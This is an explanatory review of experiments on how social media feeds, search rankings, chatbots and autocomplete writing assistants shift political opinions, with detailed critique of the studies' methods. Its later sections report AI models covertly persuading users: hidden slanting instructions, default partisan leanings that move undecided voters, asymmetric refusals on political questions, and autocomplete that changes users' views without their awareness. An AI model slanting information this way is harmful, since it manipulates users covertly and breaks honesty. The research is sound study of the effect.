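The cut in like-minded content removed few political posts, because most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. For the median American user, posts about politics make up 6.9% of the feed. If a participant had a feed like that and the cut affected political and other posts equally, like-minded political posts would have fallen from about 3.7% of the feed to 2.5%, a difference of roughly one post in 80. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, so they did not test whether more of it would have polarised people.

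Both experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, whose friends still had ranked feeds. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts will reach users with chronological feeds too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the test by Guess and colleagues could not capture this effect.

The results may also be out of date. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok.

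### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

After the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues' control group had the ranked feed, so these changes altered the baseline for their comparison with the chronological feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, which had published the study. Using a separate Facebook dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% from election day until early March 2021.

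Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the study. Without them, the ranked feed would have had about 78 untrustworthy posts (59.1 ÷ 0.76) for every 100 in the chronological feed, or 22% less instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the changes overlapped with a little over half of the study period and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

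Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers replied that their results concerned the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, that their paper had acknowledged this limit, and that their conclusions stood. It also reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures, but that Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the partnership independently, said the researchers had not widely discussed the measures. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* story that quoted the editor of *Science* as saying the paper needed no correction, although *Science* ran an editorial to alert readers.

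In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the project, rejected the charge that it gave Meta control over how the researchers coded their variables. Their critics objected in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The criticism weakens the claim about misinformation more than the result on opinions, because Bagchi and colleagues had no data on opinions. But if the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's normal ranking, which might have polarised people more. Outsiders can't check this because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the changes.

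### Two experiments in one on X

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's involvement.

The researchers recruited American X users through YouGov and asked them which feed they were using. About 76% had the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

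Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved an index of opinions about policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on the index.

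| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among policy priorities (average score, %) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (%) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative about Volodymyr Zelensky (%) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account (%) | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

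Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation, and the estimates were within 0.01 SD of zero. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are more rigid than opinions about current events, which seems plausible over the study's seven weeks.

The estimated effect of switching the ranked feed on is based on only 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about 600 of whom switched and 600 of whom did not. The individual results are uncertain, with P values mostly around 0.02, but the overall index has a P value of 0.004, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result of asking many questions. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this.

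About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension record their feed, 89% were using the one they had been assigned. About 22% of participants dropped out, at almost the same rate in both feeds. People assigned to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who weren't (22.7% and 20.9%), but the results held in a check that allows for this kind of selective dropout.

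The algorithm's effect on opinions of Zelensky is about as large as the average bound on demand effects in economics experiments, 0.13 SD. Participants knew only that the study was about X's feed, so those trying to please the researchers could have produced this result only by guessing that the algorithm was supposed to make them more critical of Zelensky.

### Why switching off may show so little

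Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose the researchers switch Ben from the chronological feed to the ranked one.

The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. In the feeds that participants recorded, 17.1% of ranked posts were conservative, compared with 14.6% of chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27.3% of ranked posts and 21.5% of chronological ones, while news outlets wrote 11.3% of ranked posts and 26.7% of chronological ones.

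In the experiment on X, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They did not follow a greater number of liberal accounts.

When a user changes which accounts he follows, his chronological feed also changes, because it shows posts from those accounts. The researchers recorded what participants would have seen in that feed. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had not.

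If Ben now switches the algorithm off, he will still see the activists' posts because he follows their accounts. Similarly, a saved playlist could keep Ana listening to jazz after her service stops recommending it.

If an algorithm's effect on opinions lasts after it is turned off, "off" tests would be a poor measure of its initial influence. Suppose the algorithm moves a new user's opinions by 0.12 SD within weeks, and the change then lasts. In an "on" test, only the group given the algorithm changes, so the groups differ by 0.12 SD. In an "off" test, both groups changed years ago, so the difference is zero. A researcher who ran only the "off" test could wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never affected opinions.

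The asymmetry between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off looks real. If the two had equal and opposite effects, switching off should have moved the index by −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.02 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way. It came from a group three times as large as the one that tested switching on, so too small a sample can't explain the asymmetry.

The table also fits a lasting early effect. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers much like those of people who had been using it all along. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, and those who chose the chronological one were older, more educated and more likely to be white, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and found the same asymmetry, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.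 People who choose to turn an algorithm off may also react differently when it comes back on.

The ranked feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm more often than the effect of using it for the first time. If the algorithm's effects last, these people should already have shown some of them before the experiment began, unless the algorithm had changed since they stopped using it.

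The evidence that followed accounts cause the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry itself. No one in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers saw one group follow new accounts and a different group keep its old ones, and inferred that a person who followed new accounts would keep them after switching the algorithm off. They had lists of followed accounts for only 2,387 participants, 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed. Long-term users of the ranked feed were also less likely to follow a conservative account than people who had just switched to it (9.8% versus 11.7%). One would expect the opposite if users steadily accumulated such accounts, although chance could explain a gap of that size.

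Changed opinions might also last even if followed accounts don't reinforce them. A user may read a few posts about Zelensky, change his mind and never reconsider. An experiment could separate the two explanations by turning off participants' algorithmic feeds and, for a random half, also removing the accounts they had started following while the feed was on.

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues comes close to such a test. It reduced how much users saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, including those they had chosen to follow, and found no effect on opinions. This is some evidence against the idea that Meta's null results occurred because users kept seeing posts from accounts they followed. But two-thirds of the like-minded content remained, and little of it was political. The experiment also ruled out only effects larger than 0.12 SD. The effects on X ranged from 0.08 to 0.12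 SD, so an effect of 0.08 SD could have gone undetected on Facebook.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their explanation also fits the experiments in which people deactivated their accounts, since leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Their reasoning is reasonable for the 2018 result, but leaving Facebook in 2020 had no clear effect on polarisation.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

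Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one type of post. Their browser extension intercepted X's ranked feed and sent it to a language model, which scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising and made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

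The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants used their normal feeds for three days. Then, for a week, some had polarising posts moved far down their feeds, and others had extra ones added near posts they would see anyway. Each treatment had its own control group. The researchers asked everyone to rate how warmly they felt toward supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

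| | Change in polarising posts seen | Change in warmth the day after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved down (727 people, including controls) | −91% | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| Posts added (529 people, including controls) | +23% | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Each result only just reaches statistical significance. The results are more convincing together, because two separate experiments produced changes in opposite directions and short surveys placed in the feed during the week produced similar results. Demand effects are also less of a concern than in most studies, because 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

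The two effects were similar in size, which is puzzling because the first treatment removed about 15 polarising posts a day and the second added only about four. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which perhaps 17 were polarising. The added posts may have been more striking than the ones people were used to, because they came from other participants' feeds. Alternatively, the true effects may differ more than the estimates do.

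Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes to about three years of growth in hostility between the parties. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects persisted. While using the feed, people reported less anger and sadness when it had fewer polarising posts, and more when it had extra ones, but the final survey found no significant effect on the emotions they associated with the past week's social media use.

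The result shows that changing the feed can affect long-time users of a ranked feed. A test that turns ranking off can therefore find an effect if it removes enough of the content that influences people. On X, switching to the chronological feed did not significantly reduce the share of conservative posts that people saw, which may be why it did not change their opinions.

The change in warmth is harder to reconcile with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's own algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. But Piccardi and colleagues showed how a feed can affect people when someone deliberately adds or removes hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X actually offered. The timing may also matter, because Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in the months before a presidential election, when people see more partisan attacks than they do in the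 summer of the year before, when Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs.

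## Slanted search results and biased chatbots

People usually open a search engine or a chatbot to learn something. This may make them easier to influence than people scrolling through a feed, since someone looking for an answer often hasn't formed an opinion yet. Search engines rank items, as X does, and most users see only the top of the list. In one analysis of about 300 million clicks, 91.5% were on the first page of results and about a third were on the first result.

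### The Kadoodle experiments

In 2015 Robert Epstein, a psychologist, and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether the order of search results can change how people intend to vote. They called such a change the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010, and said which candidate they would vote for. The researchers picked an Australian election so that the Americans would be undecided. Participants then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real results on five pages, and said again how they would vote.

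Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last. Another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither candidate.

In the first experiment, a quarter of the people who saw slanted rankings showed some awareness of the slant. The researchers then disguised it by swapping one result near the top with one that favoured the other candidate. When that result was in third place, nobody seemed to notice the slant, but votes still moved toward the favoured candidate.

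The fourth experiment repeated the disguised version online with 2,100 Americans. Gillard's support rose from 317 to 489 of the 700 people whose rankings favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 384 to 472 of the 700 whose rankings favoured him. The control group also moved toward Gillard, by about 6 votes in 100. Apart from this drift, the slanted rankings moved about 18 votes in 100 toward Gillard and 19 toward Abbott.

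For the fifth experiment, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election. Each voter saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 3.6 percentage points. Support for each candidate tended to fall among people whose rankings favoured someone else, so the gap between the two groups was larger, at roughly 5 to 7 points.

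### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson reported much larger numbers than these, because they used a measure they call vote manipulation power (VMP). If *x* people in the slanted groups support the favoured candidate before searching and *x′* support that candidate afterwards, then

VMP = (*x′* − *x*) / *x*

Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 support Gillard before they search and 63 support her afterwards. The VMP is 13 ÷ 50, or 26%, but her support has risen by only 13 percentage points.

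*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later study of the order of YouTube videos, points out that VMP equals the winning margin when a group starts out evenly split. The 26% here therefore means that Gillard would win such a group by 63 to 37. But a reader who sees that rankings can shift undecided voters "by 20% or more" will probably conclude, wrongly, that one voter in five changed sides.

| Experiment | VMP | Rise in support for the favoured candidate (percentage points) |
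|---|---|---|
| San Diego, undisguised | 48.4% | 22 |
| San Diego, result 4 swapped | 63.3% | 28 |
| San Diego, result 3 swapped | 36.7% | 16 |
| United States, online | 37.1% | 19 |
| India | 10.6% | 3.6 |

In *Watching the watchers*, Katharina Zweig argues that vote manipulation power (VMP) exaggerates the effect and is nearly impossible to interpret with three candidates. If each candidate starts with 200 supporters in a group of 600, and a slanted ranking raises the favoured one to 420, the VMP is 110%.

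Zweig also traces one of the most quoted figures, 20%, to India, where the VMP was 10.6%. It rose to 19.8% when the researchers left out the 56 people who had abandoned the favoured candidate after searching. They reasoned that a search company could learn to recognise such voters and avoid showing them slanted rankings. But some people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the ranking, and leaving out everyone who moved away from the favoured candidate would produce a positive VMP even if the ranking had no effect.

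Another widely quoted figure, 80%, is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the American online sample. The researchers looked at many overlapping subgroups, and the highest of many noisy estimates will usually be too high.

Epstein and Robertson used VMP to estimate the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2% of the vote. The arithmetic is reasonable for an evenly split two-person race, but it assumes that every undecided voter who is online searches for the candidates, sees the slanted results and still holds the new preference on election day.

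### Replications and warnings

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. Most of the 3,600 participants were American. When participants saw no warning about biased results, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment.

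Some participants saw a banner saying that the results favoured one candidate, which reduced the VMP to 22.1%. Others also saw a label next to each result showing which candidate it favoured, and this reduced the VMP to 13.8%. People who saw these labels spent more time on lower-ranked results, especially around the sixteenth, where the results began to favour the other candidate.

The researchers conclude that only alternating the results between candidates completely prevented the effect. This is almost true by definition, because an alternating ranking favours no candidate for people to move toward.

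Among participants who got no warning, the 8% who noticed the slant moved further toward the favoured candidate than the others did. Epstein and Robertson had found the same pattern and suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a slant as proof of the candidate's merits. But participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the slant, so those who did may have moved further simply because they read more of the one-sided pages.

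*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication on other topics, cites 15 papers as full or partial replications. The basic finding therefore seems reliable, at least for people who know little about a topic and have just read about it on a slanted search engine.

### Does the order itself matter?

A slanted ranking could change people's opinions by changing which pages they read or how much weight they give each page, for example if they trust the first result most. Kadoodle's rankings could have done both. A participant who read only the first page of results would have seen almost nothing in favour of the other candidate.

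Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to determine whether slanted search rankings change opinions through the order of the results or through the content of the pages people read. They gave 364 people with mild views a page of ten results on a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Five results supported the claim and five opposed it. The most slanted ranking gave one side all of the top five places, while the least slanted one mixed the two sides. About 70% of participants changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the amount of change did not detectably depend on the ranking. The researchers concluded that people may adopt the majority view among the pages they read, rather than the view of the pages at the top.

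This is weaker evidence against an effect of order than it appears, because Draws and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved but ignored the direction. Suppose that, with a mixed ranking, half of the participants move one point toward the claim and half move one point away. If a slanted ranking moved all of them one point toward it, the average amount of change would still be one point, and the test would miss the effect.

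*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) does lend some support to their explanation. In that study, more slanted rankings predicted larger changes of opinion only when people had clicked through to the articles. If opinions change because of what people read, a slanted ranking should have little effect on someone who reads several pages from both sides.

People with firm views also react differently. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) tested participants who already had strong opinions on a debated topic. Those shown slanted results read more material opposing their view but interacted less with the results page. About 19% of participants abandoned the search, which the researchers think was probably a backlash.

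Prior knowledge seems to matter even more than firm views. In the American online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about Gillard and Abbott, but 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. It was much lower still in India, where participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at around 8 out of 10. Zweig finds it unsurprising that almost any information influences people choosing between politicians they don't know or care about. Someone who has read five pages praising Gillard and one praising Abbott has reason to prefer Gillard, so much of the effect may be a change of belief based on one-sided evidence.

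Each participant also searched only once, typically for five to ten minutes, and voted again immediately afterwards. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect could be temporary. They speculate that hundreds of slanted searches would make it stronger and more stable, but they didn't test this. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side.

### How slanted are real search results?

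Robertson later led a study of what Google actually showed people, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), published in *Nature* in 2023. It compared the news in participants' search results with the news they chose to read during the 2018 and 2020 American election seasons. Each news site had a score from −1 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning).

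Google showed Republicans and Democrats fairly similar news. The differences were small, inconsistent, and at least partly due to people's search terms and characteristics such as age. In 2018, for example, people over 65 saw more right-leaning news than people under 25. Republicans and Democrats differed more clearly in the news they chose to read. After the researchers accounted for search terms and demographics, strong Republicans chose news that was 0.08 to 0.10 further right than independents' choices, and strong Democrats chose news 0.03 to 0.10 further left.

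This is good evidence against the idea that Google shows each user very different political results. It is less relevant to Epstein and Robertson's main worry, which is that many voters see results slanted towards the same candidate. If Google ranked pro-Gillard pages first for everyone, comparing the results seen by Gillard's and Abbott's supporters would reveal no difference. To detect such a slant, researchers would have to compare the rankings with a standard of balance, and people disagree about what that should be.

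Even so, Kadoodle's first page gave one candidate at least five of the six places. The experiments don't show how much influence a milder slant, such as four places out of six, would have.

### Chatbots with an added slant

A search engine that favours one side still lets users open other pages, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer, and users may not know which facts it has left out. Search engines and voice assistants began giving single answers before chatbots became popular, and *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* extended the Kadoodle method to answer boxes and a simulated Amazon Alexa.

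In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) added hidden text to each message to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, so that it would respond as a liberal, a conservative or a neutral assistant. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, knew only that they would be talking to AI models. Unlike the chatbots in later experiments on persuading voters, these had no instructions to win an argument.

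In one task, people asked the chatbot about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81% began by asking what the subject was. On two subjects that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot moved people from both parties to the right compared with the neutral one. The odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high.

The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on those topics, probably because the "neutral" chatbot had already moved both parties to the left. The neutral chatbot may have been slanted, or people may have liked the ideas once they understood them. The experiment had no group that learned about the topics without a chatbot, so it can't separate these explanations.

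In the other task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They sent their plan to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8.5% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved a similar share in the opposite direction.

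These are large changes after an average of about five messages. But the participants were only playing mayor and had just received advice, which nearly half of them asked for directly. Some may have revised their budgets because revising seemed to be the point of the exercise. The neutral chatbot gave feedback too, so a general willingness to revise can't explain why the changes went in the direction of each chatbot's slant, but a wish to follow whatever advice they received could explain it.

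The three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the sample was too small to rule out a protective effect. They measured opinions and budgets only immediately after the conversations.

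### Slants that models have by default

Most users talk to chatbots that haven't been secretly instructed to be conservative or liberal, but these may still have a political leaning from their training. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models to vote 100 times each for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, then the expected candidates in the American presidential election. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him 74 and 84 times.

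Some of this leaning seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The model Mixtral chose Biden 47 times out of 100 before that training and every time afterwards. The models also refused to answer 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of those about Trump's.

The researchers then had 695 registered voters exchange five messages about the candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the models the topic but did not instruct them to persuade anyone, so the slant was present by default. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100% between the two candidates to show how they leaned. Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and his lead in a simulated vote rose from 0.7% to 4.6%.

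Biden's lead grew more than his average support because even a slight preference counts as a full vote. If three people in a group of 100 are exactly undecided and each moves to 55% for Biden, the group's average rises by only 0.15 points, but Biden gains three votes and his lead rises by 3 points. About 24% of the voters who began exactly undecided moved toward Biden, while average support among people who already supported him stayed at 93%.

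People who had used a chatbot moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further toward Biden than a control group of 240 people who wrote down their political thoughts without one. A shift this small could partly be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

It is less clear that the models' leaning caused the change. Every chatbot in the experiment leaned toward Biden, so the researchers had no neutral one for comparison. Llama 3 leaned furthest toward him and GPT-4 Turbo the least, yet GPT-4 Turbo had the largest estimated effect overall. Among undecided voters, more pro-Biden answers were associated with larger shifts toward him. Among Trump supporters there was no clear relationship, and some disliked the chatbot's slant so much that they moved further toward Trump. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which features of the conversations changed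 people's minds.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) links opinion change more directly to the models' own leanings. The researchers compared 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges, and found that the models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out. In a preregistered experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position. By the paper's comparison, this shift is at least as large as the typical effect of professional campaign advertising.

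People may also absorb a slant when they aren't discussing policy. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, written either in its default style or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All of the summaries were factually accurate. The researchers then asked for opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored them from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

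| Summary | Source of the slant | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | – | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | Present by default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | Added by researchers | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | Added by researchers | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The change was 0.1 points on the five-point scale, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is small enough for demand effects to be a concern, although each person read only one version of each event.

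The result for the default summaries is also less secure than the others. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, while the liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three. Both events were protests by workers or minority students, and a sympathetic account of either could easily make readers more liberal. The researchers found that GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests, but they didn't test whether those summaries changed opinions. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasize, so the experiment measures the difference between two sources rather than how far GPT-4o's summaries are from neutral.

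*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, describes the effects as "modest" and suggests that they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Each participant read just two summaries, so the experiment didn't test this.

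## Writing assistants that favour one side

The people in Shu and colleagues' experiment read slanted text that someone else had written, but a writing assistant can put the slant into the user's own text. Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence, and the writer can accept the suggestion with one key or keep typing. Suggestions that favour one side of an issue are covert persuasion, meaning an undisclosed slant that a system introduces while the user is doing something else.

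### A post about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in a discussion on a mock-up of Reddit about whether social media is good for society. A random third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. When a participant paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey, which they could accept word by word.

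The researchers slanted the model's suggestions with a hidden instruction placed before the participant's text. With this instruction alone, the suggestions still matched the views of participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

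Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the posts. The participants later answered a survey on whether social media is good for society.

| | Sentences arguing it is bad (%) | Sentences arguing it is good (%) | Survey answer "no" (%) | Survey answer "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant argued it is bad | 53 | 18 | 41 | 26 |
| No assistant | 36 | 28 | 33 | 35 |
| Assistant argued it is good | 25 | 45 | 25 | 45 |

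According to the paper, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. The share of sentences arguing this rose from 28% to 45%, a factor of 1.6.

In the survey, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Each shift is equivalent to about 17 or 18 people in 100 moving one step, for example from "no" to "neutral".

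The control group had no assistant, so comparing with it could confuse the effect of the slant with the effect of having any assistant. Comparing the two assistant groups avoids this problem, and the difference is large, with 45% answering "yes" in one group and 26% in the other. Demand effects probably explain little of this difference, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and the researchers did not ask the main question straight after the writing task.

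They also waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistants affected even these recollections, by about 0.14 SD, so some people may not have realised that they had changed their minds.

Among people whose recalled opinion was the opposite of the one the assistant favoured, 52% agreed that its slanted suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and 30% disagreed.

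Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. For most of the rest, the participant began the sentence and the assistant finished it. About a quarter of participants accepted no text from the assistant.

To see whether haste mattered, Jakesch and colleagues scored each sentence −1 if it argued that social media is bad, 1 if it argued that social media is good, and 0 otherwise. The assistants moved the average post by 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers reported this breakdown for the posts but not for the survey answers, so we don't know whether quick writers also changed their opinions more. They add that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, but this is hard to interpret because people accepted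 more suggestions when they already agreed with them.

### More divisive issues

Many people have mixed feelings about social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested more divisive issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured the tests, some wrote alone, and others read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured these people's opinions weeks earlier.

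In both experiments, people who used the assistant moved toward its side. In the second, the control group's opinions did not shift, so writing an essay on the subject was not enough to cause the change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports an effect of almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 9 for the social media question. Both are well above the 3 to 5 points that Liu and colleagues found in the few cases where slanted video recommendations had any detectable effect.

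Most participants were again unaware of the assistant's bias and its influence on them. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

### Reading, writing or convenience

Suppose Ana mildly supports a subsidy for a jazz club and is writing to her city council about it. She types "A subsidy would", and her writing assistant suggests "take money away from schools that need it more". She accepts the suggestion, finishes the letter and later says in a survey that she opposes the subsidy.

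The argument about schools may have convinced her, as it might have in a newspaper. She may instead have persuaded herself by writing it in a letter under her own name. Or she may have accepted the words only to finish the letter.

Convenience explains part of what people wrote, since quick writers' posts leaned further toward the assistant's side. But convenience alone can't explain the survey answers, because the survey offered no suggestions to accept. In the experiment on standardised testing, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggestions.

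The assistant also saved people little time. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, after roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They may still have found writing with it easier. One of 19 people the researchers interviewed about similar sessions said that coming up with a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether she agreed.

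The fixed list of arguments tests whether the text alone persuades people. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the assistant had a stronger effect than the list, and concluded that people are influenced partly by working the assistant's views into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, says more cautiously that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the effect.

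The cautious wording seems better. A reader can skim a list, but the suggestions appeared at the cursor when the writer paused and were written to fit the sentence, so people with the assistant may simply have paid more attention to the arguments. A closer comparison would have some participants watch a replay of another person's session, with the same suggestions at the same speed, without writing anything themselves.

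Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the idea that the assistant's text persuaded writers. If good arguments were winning them over, the posts should have leaned further toward the assistant's side as they went on, but they leaned that way from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because writers can accept suggested words in the first sentence that they don't yet believe, and five sentences leave little room for a gradual change.

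Self-persuasion is also hard to reconcile with the opinion change among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. These people chose not to accept any, so they aren't a random sample. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from its side than average, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

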